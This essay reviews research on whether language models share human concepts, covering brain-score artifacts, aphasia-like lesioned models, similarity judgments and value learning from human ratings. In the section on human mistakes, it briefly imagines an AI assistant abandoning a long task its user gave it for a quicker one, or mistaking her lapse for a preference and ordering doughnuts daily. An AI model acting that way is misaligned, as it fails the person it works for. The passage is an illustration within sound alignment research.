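The best-known brain scores come from a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who tested 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, accounting for 100 percent of the explainable variation (the part that isn't noise) in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also scored higher, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, so the team suggested that the transformer design itself might make a model more brainlike.

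Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of this to the choice of test data. In one of the three experiments, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time. The 2021 study randomly assigned sentences to the training or test data, so a test sentence often had neighbors from its own passage in the training data. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can therefore do well by interpolating between neighboring sentences, much as someone could guess Tuesday's temperature from Monday's and Wednesday's without knowing any meteorology.

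To demonstrate the problem, Hadidi and colleagues built a model with no information about words. It gave each passage its own code and gave nearby sentences within a passage similar codes. With random assignment, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers largely reversed in the passage experiment, with the middle layers now predicting best, and GPT-type models no longer consistently beat other designs.

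The high scores of 2021 were thus partly a measurement artifact. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, examined what models could still predict when whole passages were held out. In the two experiments that used passages, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98 and 100 percent of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. A transformer encodes each word's position even before training, and summing its activations over a sentence also reveals the sentence's length. The untrained model's score is therefore not evidence that its design is brainlike.

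For the trained model, they added features one at a time, starting with the simplest. The table shows how much of the variation that GPT-2 XL predicted could also be predicted from these features.

| Features included so far | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + senses of ambiguous words | 86.2% | 92.5% |
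| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A static word embedding assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. Words with similar uses get similar lists, but "mouse" gets the same list whether the text is about rodents or computers.

A word embedding that puts "wolf" near "dog" groups words roughly as people do, and if brain responses follow the same grouping, the match is a modest kind of shared concept. But word embeddings alone can't produce errors in verb number or fallacies in reasoning, because they don't process sentences. Most of the brain score in these experiments therefore comes from features that could not produce these errors.

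### Nastase's reply

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed a preprint of the 2026 paper in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He called it "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field because of them. He listed more than a dozen studies that had held out continuous stretches of text or entire stories, and pointed out that many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for simple features such as word rate.

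He also argued that some of the 2021 results may be true even though they don't hold in these recordings. The three experiments had only ten, five and five participants, and two of them used isolated sentences or short passages. In much larger samples, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people, models that predict words better have predicted brain activity better. The analysis also covered only brain regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. These regions may be uniformly active during any sentence, which leaves little variation for a language model to explain.

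The published paper similarly concedes that many studies avoid these faults. Still, Nastase mainly defends the claim that language models predict brain activity. Better-designed studies can establish that claim without showing why the prediction works.

### One story in three languages

Two studies from 2026 investigated why language models can predict brain activity, using recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted activity in similar brain regions in all three languages. The choice of model layer hardly affected the match. Contextual embeddings did not consistently predict activity better than static ones, although they explained some additional variation.

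If the brain and the model processed the story through similar stages, early layers should best match regions that handle simple features of speech, and later layers should best match regions that combine meanings. Yang, He and colleagues found little sign of this. They also tested whether the best-matching layers had a particular level of surprisal or compressed information the most, and found that neither was true. They conclude that the match probably reflects information that changes little between layers, such as what words mean, and reveals little about shared computation.

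Guo and colleagues used the same recordings to compare models trained mainly on different languages. Baichuan2-7B has the same design and size as LLaMA-2-7B, but about 55 percent of its training text was Chinese, while about 90 percent of LLaMA's was English. XLM-R was trained on text in many languages. The table gives their scores as a share of the noise ceiling.

| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
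|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The match therefore depends on the text a model was trained on. A model's design can't explain why LLaMA does better in English and Baichuan in Chinese. Each language had its own scanning site, but differences between the sites can't easily explain the result either, because a poor scanner should have lowered both models' scores.

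This result is compatible with shared concepts, because a model that reads Chinese badly will miss much of the meaning of the Chinese version, even though listeners in all three countries heard the same story and presumably understood it in similar ways. The result is equally compatible with copying, because a model can only copy the habits of writers whose language it has learned.

### Stricter tests

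Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a higher standard. To pass, a model had to predict brain activity better than simple features did, and better than scrambled versions of its own activations, such as activations shifted in time or taken from text with the words out of order. It also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between different brain recordings, lose accuracy in the expected way when Jia removed a particular kind of information, and come reasonably close to the level of agreement between recordings. None of the 146 combinations of model and brain data passed, though many would have under looser rules. For example, the model predicted better than simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons.

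An artificial signal that Jia planted in the data passed every test, so passing was possible, but real brain recordings did not always pass. When Jia used one brain recording in place of the language model to match another, repeated recordings in one dataset passed all nine checks of the pattern of similarities and the level of agreement, while recordings from different people in another dataset passed none. Also, the model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so in most cases there was little match for the stricter controls to explain away. Jia's results are good evidence that a positive prediction score is not enough to show that language models represent text as brains do, but weaker evidence that they don't.

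The same problem appears in vision. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues found in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) that very different vision models seemed to match the brain about equally well on a standard test. They then compared each model with several visual regions at once. A model whose activations resemble those of one region should also be as similar to the other regions as that region is. The pattern of similarities between regions was highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it. Höfling and colleagues conclude that standard scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that claiming a model computes like the brain requires stronger evidence.

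### Better models, closer matches

Other studies suggest that the match is more than an artifact. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 models trained on text with similar models trained on proteins and found that only the text models matched the brain. The match held after a large reduction in the number of brain measurements and with other measures of similarity.

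The comparison with protein models rules out the possibility that any trained transformer would match, but it can't show whether the match goes beyond word meanings, because protein models contain no information about English words. Parra also found that removing information about word position lowered the brain scores. This may mean that word order matters, or the scores may have dropped because position codes help to reveal sentence length. Parra's 243 sentences come from the second passage experiment in the table above, where Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length was especially important.

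In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) held out whole passages from the same two experiments. They paired each voxel with the single model unit whose activity best matched it, then repeated the test after rotating the activations. A rotation mixes the units together but preserves the distances between sentences, so a similarity analysis based on those distances would give the same result. After rotation, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and it fell for all 12 models. Individual units therefore match brain responses slightly but consistently better than arbitrary mixtures of units do, though the average correlations are very small in both cases.

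The largest study, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the photographs, and the language models processed captions. Models that performed better on standard benchmarks had activations more like the brain's, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. This similarity also tended to develop earlier in training than good performance did, so Shen and colleagues suggest that brainlike representations may be a step toward higher capabilities.

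The figure of 0.89 measures how closely brain similarity and performance rise together, not how similar any model is to a brain. Because the people were looking at pictures, the result isn't about how they process language. The 2026 conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* adds the caveat that the language results reflect a match between visual and semantic information.

Shen and colleagues compare the trend to convergent evolution, in which vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes. If convergence extended to moral concepts, it would help value learning, because capable models would acquire humanlike moral concepts without anyone building them in. But Darwin's point about useful similarities applies here too. If any system that describes photographs well ends up with similar activations, finding them in a particular model reveals little about its other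 concepts.

The trend also contrasts with some of the evidence from errors. DeepSeek-R1 and many of the most accurate vision models shared fewer mistakes with people than weaker models did. If better models have more brainlike activations but make fewer humanlike errors, losing those errors is a poor guide to how a model represents things. But Shen and colleagues compared brain similarity with performance, not with how humanlike the models' mistakes were, so this is only a possibility.

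### Naming errors after a stroke

One line of brain research does compare errors. Aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, often from a stroke, leads to characteristic mistakes in naming pictures. A person looking at a butterfly might say "moth", which is related in meaning, or "buttercup", which only sounds similar. Others say an invented word such as "flitterfly", or nothing at all.

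In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the naming mistakes of people with aphasia by damaging LLaVA 1.6, an open model that handles pictures and text. The intact model correctly named 158 of the 175 pictures in a standard test. The researchers then added random noise to the weights in one of its 40 language layers. They created 4,000 kinds of damage by varying the layer, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise. They compared the damaged model's answers with those of 278 people with aphasia.

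The researchers sorted all the answers into seven categories, including correct answers, errors of meaning and failures to respond. For 79.5 percent of the people, at least one kind of damage to the model produced a similar number of answers to the person's in every category. For 97.8 percent, at least six categories matched. The researchers based their margin for "similar" on how much people's results vary when they retake the test.

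The main exception was errors that were real words but only sounded like the right one, which were much rarer in the model. This exception is large because these were the most common kind of spoken error among the people with aphasia, who made an average of 20 each, compared with 7 errors of meaning.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortage of sound errors in the same model and offers an explanation. People build a word from its sounds, and a stroke can disrupt that process. Language models work with whole words or pieces of words, so damage is more likely to make them choose a different word.

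Copying is an unlikely explanation for the errors of meaning. A model may have been trained on text about people with aphasia, but there is no reason to expect random noise in one layer to reproduce what that text describes. It is more likely that the model represents butterflies and moths as similar, so a small disturbance replaces one with the other. This is some evidence that the model and people group concepts in the same way, though only at the basic level that static word embeddings also capture.

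The match is also looser than it appears from the percentages. Yang, Guan and colleagues compared how many errors fell into each category, not which pictures led to errors, so a model and a patient could match closely while failing on different pictures. The researchers could also search 4,000 kinds of damage for one that produced errors like a given patient's, which is much easier than predicting in advance how the model will fail. However, comparisons with random baselines showed that the matches depended on how the error categories go together, not just on each category's range.

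Fridriksson and colleagues also linked the language model's errors to places in the brain. They trained a statistical model on stroke patients to predict the location of brain damage from a person's errors, then gave it the language model's errors. They compared the predicted damage with the actual damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to the language model's. The prediction matched these patients better than random patients for 67 percent of the kinds of damage in picture naming and 68 percent in sentence completion, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

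The language model may have contributed little to this success. The researchers used the same error counts to predict the damage and to choose the five patients, and they trained the predictor on human patients. Made-up error counts could therefore also produce a better match than random patients would. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the link they found between types of error and brain pathways may come from the human training data. Two of them have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the technology.

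A study that used running text instead of picture names found much larger differences. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models with about a billion parameters each and set some or all of the weights to zero in one component at a time. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for symptoms of aphasia in the resulting text and in 6,000 samples of human speech, five-sixths of which came from people with aphasia.

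| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in models and humans. In a smaller set of texts scored by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 model samples. Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition, so the figure for loops is probably too high. That choice doesn't obviously explain why the models so rarely had trouble finding words.

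*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports a closer resemblance. Damaging components linked to a particular type of aphasia produced more aphasia-like text than the same amount of random damage. Roll and colleagues also found that some kinds of damage resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but they considered the differences between the damaged models and people far larger.

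Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers selected the damage. Yang, Guan and colleagues looked for the damage that best imitated each patient, while Roll and colleagues described the usual effects of damage. A damaged model can apparently match a particular patient's errors, at least in how many of each kind it makes, but damage doesn't usually make a model fail like a person.

### Whether brain data can explain a shared error

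Brain data can't yet show whether a shared error comes from humanlike concepts or from one of the rival explanations. Except in the aphasia studies, participants listened to stories, read ordinary sentences, or looked at photographs or videos. Their recordings show how closely a model matches the brain in general, and that match is about equally likely whether the model has humanlike concepts or is copying. Either way, the model has learned what words mean from human text, and word meanings seem to account for much of the match.

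A high brain score makes it only slightly less likely that a model's concepts are wholly unlike ours, since a list of word embeddings scores nearly as well in some experiments. It also wouldn't rule out shared difficulty as the explanation for shared errors. Even if a person's and a model's activations match on easier sentences, both may get a harder sentence wrong, each in its own way.

An existing technique could provide a better test. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes versions of BERT, an older Google model, that researchers trained to match the brain poorly. On recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the match was significantly worse for six participants than with a version trained to preserve it, but the two versions predicted words about equally well. This counts against the idea that a model needs brainlike activations to predict words well.

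Researchers could give both versions of the model the sentences about keys and cabinets. If both made the same agreement errors, the errors would not depend on whatever only the better version shares with the brain. If the version that matches the brain less well made less human-like errors, that would link the brain score directly to this shared mistake.

Researchers could also record people's brain activity as they make the error. An fMRI scan every two seconds is too slow to separate one word from the next, but electrodes on the brain's surface are fast enough. Researchers could fit an encoding model on ordinary sentences and then apply it to sentences with a wrong verb. If the language model's activations predicted the brain's response equally well when readers noticed the error and when they missed it, the model and the brain would probably be making the error in similar ways.

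Moral errors would be harder to study this way, because a judgment about a dilemma takes many seconds and involves much more of the brain than finding a verb's subject. Researchers would also need brain recordings of people judging moral cases, and a model that predicts how someone's brain responds to *The Little Prince* may do much worse on those recordings.

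## Similarity judgments and the learning of human values

A more direct way to compare concepts is to ask people and models which things are alike. This works even when neither makes mistakes, so it suits models that rarely err. It measures representational alignment, the degree to which two systems agree on how similar things are.

### Finding the odd one out

In the usual task, people see three objects and choose the odd one out. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analyzing the answers, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo treats the suit and the car as the most similar pair, perhaps because both are man-made.

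The largest set of human answers uses photographs of 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS collection. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible trios, and 12,340 people judged 4.7 million of them. A statistical method gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension along which objects seem to vary. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the dimensions are easy to interpret because the numbers are never negative and most are close to zero. The human answers produced 66 dimensions, including "animal-related", "red" and "tubular".

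To get the similarity $S$ of two objects, researchers multiply their values on each dimension and add up the results. The probability that someone picks object $a$ as the odd one out then depends on how similar the other two are:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}}}{e^{S_{ab}} + e^{S_{ac}} + e^{S_{bc}}}$$

Suppose the suit and the car have a similarity of 1.0, the suit and the flamingo 0.2, and the flamingo and the car 0.1. The formula gives a probability of 0.54 that someone picks the flamingo. In practice, two people who judge the same random trio agree only about two-thirds of the time.

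### Two models on 4.7 million trios

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision the same 4.7 million questions. They gave GPT-3.5 the objects' names and short definitions, and gave Gemini the photographs. They then built a similarity map from each model's answers, keeping 66 dimensions to match the human map.

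Of these 66 dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a lenient threshold, since dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance. The matches included animals, food, vehicles and electronics. The models also made some finer distinctions than people did, such as GPT-3.5's separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks.

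Unlike people, neither model had dimensions for red or black. For GPT-3.5 this could be a measurement artifact, because it worked from definitions, which don't give the color of the object in the photograph. Gemini saw the colors but still didn't sort the objects by them. Other studies also find that models match people least well on what people learn through their senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on about 4,400 words and found that the models recovered the features unrelated to sensing and movement but not the sensorimotor ones. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o looked at pictures of materials and agreed with people on 47 percent of odd-one-out choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

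A model's similarity map also depends on how researchers measure it. Du and colleagues built one map from each model's answers and another from its internal activations, and the correlation between the two was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reported a similar problem in older models, whose maps changed from task to task more than people's did. By contrast, *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* found that the neurons responsible for particular concepts match human similarity judgments about as well as people match one another. A model may therefore contain a humanlike map without using it for every task. Value learning depends on which map the model uses to extend a judgment to a new case.

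### Which models have humanlike maps

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models to find out what makes a model's representations humanlike. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 of the THINGS objects, such as which of two objects is more similar to a third.

Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, was the best predictor of a humanlike map. Models with wider layers also matched people better. Larger models did too, but size made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the other features. Training on images didn't help, but the study included few models trained that way. The results were broadly similar for 213 emotion words, which are closer to human values than words like "banjo" and "lion".

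The effect of instruction tuning may partly be an artifact of the task. Models had to reply with only the name of an item, and a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may answer erratically even if its concepts are humanlike. Scores on a test of instruction following correlated with alignment at 0.68, which fits this explanation. Instruction tuning also doesn't make models more human in every way, since it was the chatbot version of Llama that had a strong omission bias in the study by Cheung and colleagues.

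Among the most capable models, general ability is a poor guide to how well a model matches people. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a set of static word embeddings, did notably well, so this test may largely measure word meaning, as with brain scores. Language models had a larger advantage over FastText in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used activations instead of answers. Llama 3 70B's activations predicted 52 percent of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 43 percent for FastText. The most any method could achieve is about 67 percent, because people disagree with one another.

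Developers can also train models to match the human map. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) does this with the 66 human dimensions. After this training, a good score on the same task is weaker evidence that the model's other concepts are humanlike, because the model has learned from the answers.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often adjust a model's representations before comparing them with people's. They multiply the model's activations by a matrix of weights chosen to fit human answers, a method similar to the one used to calculate a brain score. For a layer with 1,000 units, the full matrix has a million weights. The adjustment greatly improves predictions of human answers, but it may also make a model look more humanlike than it is.

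Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with model recovery, which checks a method on data whose true source is known:

1. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments.
2. They picked one fitted model and had it generate synthetic answers that varied as much as people's do.
3. They fitted all 20 models to the synthetic answers from scratch and tested which one best predicted answers they had held back.
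4. They repeated this with each model as the source and counted how often the source won.

If the method worked perfectly, the source would always win. Guessing would identify it 5 percent of the time.

| What the method had to identify | Synthetic answers used for fitting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 models | Thousands | Below 20% |
| One of 20 models | 100,000 | Below 50% |
| One of 20 models | 4.2 million | Below 80% |
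| One of 30 models | 4.2 million | About 70% |
| The source's type of training | 4.2 million | 73.7% |

A version of CLIP often predicted another model's answers better than the model that had generated them. Fitting moves each model's representation towards the human one, and the models whose representations had to move furthest were the hardest to identify as the source of their answers. Giving all the models the same number of weights didn't help. Using fewer weights made the source easier to identify, but the models then predicted human answers less well.

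In a real experiment the source is the human mind, which isn't among the candidates, so passing this test would be necessary but not sufficient. Avitan and Golan's result shows that after so much fitting, the model that best predicts people need not be the one most like them. It doesn't show that the models' maps are unlike ours. The comparison by Studdiford and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because they only rotated, scaled and shifted each map. Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how serious the problem is for brain recordings.

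### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system can't reliably learn what people value without knowing the concepts they use. For example, the system might infer that someone standing in a bike lane wants a bicycle to hit them, when the person just doesn't know it's a bike lane.

Their experiments use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers what they find rewarding. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building that she wrongly assumes is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A standard system concludes that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues' system infers both her rewards $R$ and her own understanding of what her actions would lead to, $\tilde{T}$, from the path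 $\zeta$ that she takes:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Both systems inferred the preferences of simulated walkers from their paths through simple mazes with shortcuts that some walkers overlook. When a walker needed a shortcut to reach its preferred goal but didn't notice it, the standard system confidently inferred the wrong preference. The new system inferred the right one, as did 70 percent of the 100 people who saw the same paths. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the new system's and 0.76 with the standard system's, but this comparison is rough because it covers only four scenarios.

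Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a system can lose by ignoring $\tilde{T}$:

$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{mismatch}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now, and the mismatch is how far the person's understanding is from reality. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 90 times the largest reward multiplied by the mismatch. The formula shows that misunderstanding someone's concepts could lose a lot of reward, particularly when the distant future matters, but it doesn't show how much is usually lost.

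The word "prerequisite" is stronger than the maze results justify. To interpret Alice's choice, the system has to know that she thinks the building is locked, but it doesn't have to think so itself. Similarly, a zoologist can predict that a small child will call a whale a fish. A system with very different concepts could in principle learn human values if it had an accurate model of ours. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues argue more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

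### Generalizing a moral rating

If a system judges similarity as people do, it can identify which new cases resemble the ones people have already judged. Suppose people rate stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper at 10 out of 100 and buying coffee at a café at 80, but the system has no rating for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. If 50 is neutral, the theft is rated 40 points below neutral and the coffee purchase 30 points above.

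When the two rated acts have nothing in common, a simple method is to multiply each of these differences by the new act's similarity to the corresponding rated act, then add the results to 50. The similarities below are invented.

| Map | Similarity to stealing | Similarity to buying coffee | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 − 32 + 6 = 24 |
| Based on topic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 − 8 + 24 = 66 |

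The second map puts the taxi ride near the coffee because both involve paying for a service. Both systems have learned the same two ratings perfectly, but the second system would rate cheating the driver as acceptable.

With more acts, which may resemble one another, the general formula is

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ holds the known ratings, measured from neutral, $K$ holds the similarities among the rated acts and $K_*$ holds their similarities to the new one. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used this formula to predict how an inaccurate map affects learning. In simplified cases, they showed that the estimates get worse as the system's similarities move away from people's, and that errors in $K_*$ do more harm than errors in $K$. The taxi example behaves the same way. Lowering the taxi ride's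 similarity to stealing from 0.8 to 0.5 moves the humanlike estimate by 12 points, from 24 to 36. Raising the similarity between the two rated acts by the same amount, from 0 to 0.3, moves it by 8, to 16.

### Learning ten values by trial and error

Wynn and colleagues then tested the prediction with a multi-armed bandit, a task in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. The options were 50 short descriptions of acts, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." One group of 200 people rated how similar the acts were, and another 200 rated the acts from 0 to 100 on ten values, with 20 people for each value.

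At each of 1,000 steps, the system chose one of ten acts and received a reward close to the average human rating. It learned from 25 of the acts, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the act below 50. Each version of the system used a fixed similarity map from one of 20 language models, and the versions differed only in that map.

In their first simulations, Wynn and colleagues used artificial ratings and corrupted a perfect map by varying amounts. Systems with more accurate maps earned more reward and made fewer immoral choices. Systems whose maps fell below a certain accuracy did worse than a standard learner that ignored similarity.

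For the human ratings, the table shows how the language models' alignment with people correlated with reward and the number of bad choices.

| Value | Reward, while learning | Bad choices, while learning | Reward, new acts | Bad choices, new acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
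| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten values, systems with more humanlike maps chose better among new acts. For the same nine, rewards on new acts depended more on similarities between old and new acts than on similarities among the old acts, as the theory predicts. The exception was difficulty, and Wynn and colleagues suggest that how hard an act is depends on the person, so people may have no common standard for a model to learn.

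There is weaker evidence that a humanlike map makes a system safer while it learns. Systems with more humanlike maps made slightly more bad choices while learning morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion. Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly acts rated just below 50, and that the same systems chose far fewer very bad acts. That explanation fits the systems' higher rewards, but it also means that a simple count of bad choices is a poor measure of safety.

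The correlations are also less certain than their reported significance suggests. Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of them, including some correlations under 0.15. Correlations that small can't be that significant with only 20 data points, so they must have counted repeated runs with the same language model separately. The models also covered a narrow range, since even the best, GPT-4, had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's similarity judgments.

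A model with a better map might also be a better model overall. To test whether the map itself affects performance, Wynn and colleagues gradually blended the human similarity judgments into each model's map. Performance improved for every model, which is stronger evidence of the map's effect than the correlations are.

A further control used a map based only on the length of each description. While learning morality, a system with this map made 594 bad choices in 1,000, compared with 38 for one with the human map. When the reward was the description's length, the system with the length map earned more during learning. These results confirm that human similarity judgments are useful for learning human values in particular, not for every task, but length is a weak comparison. A map that groups acts by their legal status would be a harder test.

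People may judge stealing and refusing to pay a driver to be similar partly because both are wrong. Their similarity judgments would then already contain some of the moral ratings that the system is supposed to learn, which would give the human map an unfair advantage. The map would be just as useful, but this limits what we can infer from the THINGS studies, because a model that sorts animals and tools as people do may still sort betrayals and favors differently.

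Nine chatbots also did the task directly, with earlier acts and rewards listed in the prompt. They hardly ever chose an immoral act, and their alignment with people correlated only weakly with reward (0.10) and immoral choices (−0.16). Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the chatbots' earlier training on human preferences, which left little room for improvement. The task is too easy to show whether closer alignment with people would help current models learn values. It also covers only 50 acts, rated by English speakers in the United States.

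### What shared errors could add

Wynn and colleagues didn't measure shared errors, so their results can't show whether a model that makes the same mistakes as humans learns human values any better. Similarity judgments have clear advantages for choosing a model to learn from human ratings. They have no right answers, so a very accurate model isn't at a disadvantage, as it can be when researchers measure error consistency. They also supply the similarities that the learning formula needs.

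A similarity map might predict some errors. If a model treats cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" and "to shave him" as nearly the same act, we should expect it to rate them almost equally, as GPT-4o-mini did. Studdiford and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with more humanlike representations also made more humanlike errors, so the similarity and error measures probably overlap.

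A model's errors are more informative than its similarity judgments when the similarities it states differ from the ones it relies on. A model might label shaming and shaving as quite different but still give both acts the same rating. Its similarity judgments would make it look better suited to value learning than it is. Some errors depend on the wording of the question rather than on the act. A similarity map gives each act a single position, so it can't predict that a model will approve of an act under one wording and reject it under another.

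Researchers could extend the bandit experiment to test whether shared errors add anything to the similarity map. They would measure each model's map and the errors it shares with humans on a separate set of moral cases, then see which better predicted the model's choices among new acts. If the errors didn't improve on predictions from the map alone, there would be little reason to use them when choosing a model for value learning.

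## Human mistakes in value learning

Suppose Dana decides in the morning to have lunch at a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and when she reaches it, she goes in and has doughnuts instead. An AI assistant that has learned from people could predict this mistake and suggest a route that avoids the shop. It could also make the same kind of mistake itself, dropping a long task she gave it for a quick and less useful one. Or it could treat the mistake as what Dana wants and order doughnuts for her every day.

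Shared-error tests mostly can't tell whether a model is predicting a human mistake or making the mistake itself, at least if the model was trained to continue human text. If a person would write a wrong answer, the model produces the same words whether predicting the person or reasoning badly. The tests also don't show whether the model would treat the error as something to aim for.

Researchers can try to separate how a model expects people to choose from how it chooses itself by testing each in its own task. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles. In one task, the models predicted what a participant would choose, and in another they made the choice themselves. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option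 that pays most on average, and its own choices had a correlation of 0.90. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that option.

GPT-4o therefore treated the two tasks almost alike and showed little of the human pattern in either. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes many mistakes from text before models learn from it, which would limit how many errors a model can copy. They meant the second task to simulate participants, so it may not show how GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf.

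### Learning from a lapse

A system that infers people's preferences from their behavior needs some account of their mistakes. Such systems usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random errors. If Dana ends up with doughnuts on two days out of three and at a café on the other, a system built on that assumption concludes that she prefers doughnuts and that going to the café was an error.

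*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argues that many human errors are systematic. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model that predicts the smoking well can still be wrong about what the person values. The same caution applies to Centaur, which was trained only to predict people's choices.

Evans and colleagues modeled two kinds of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

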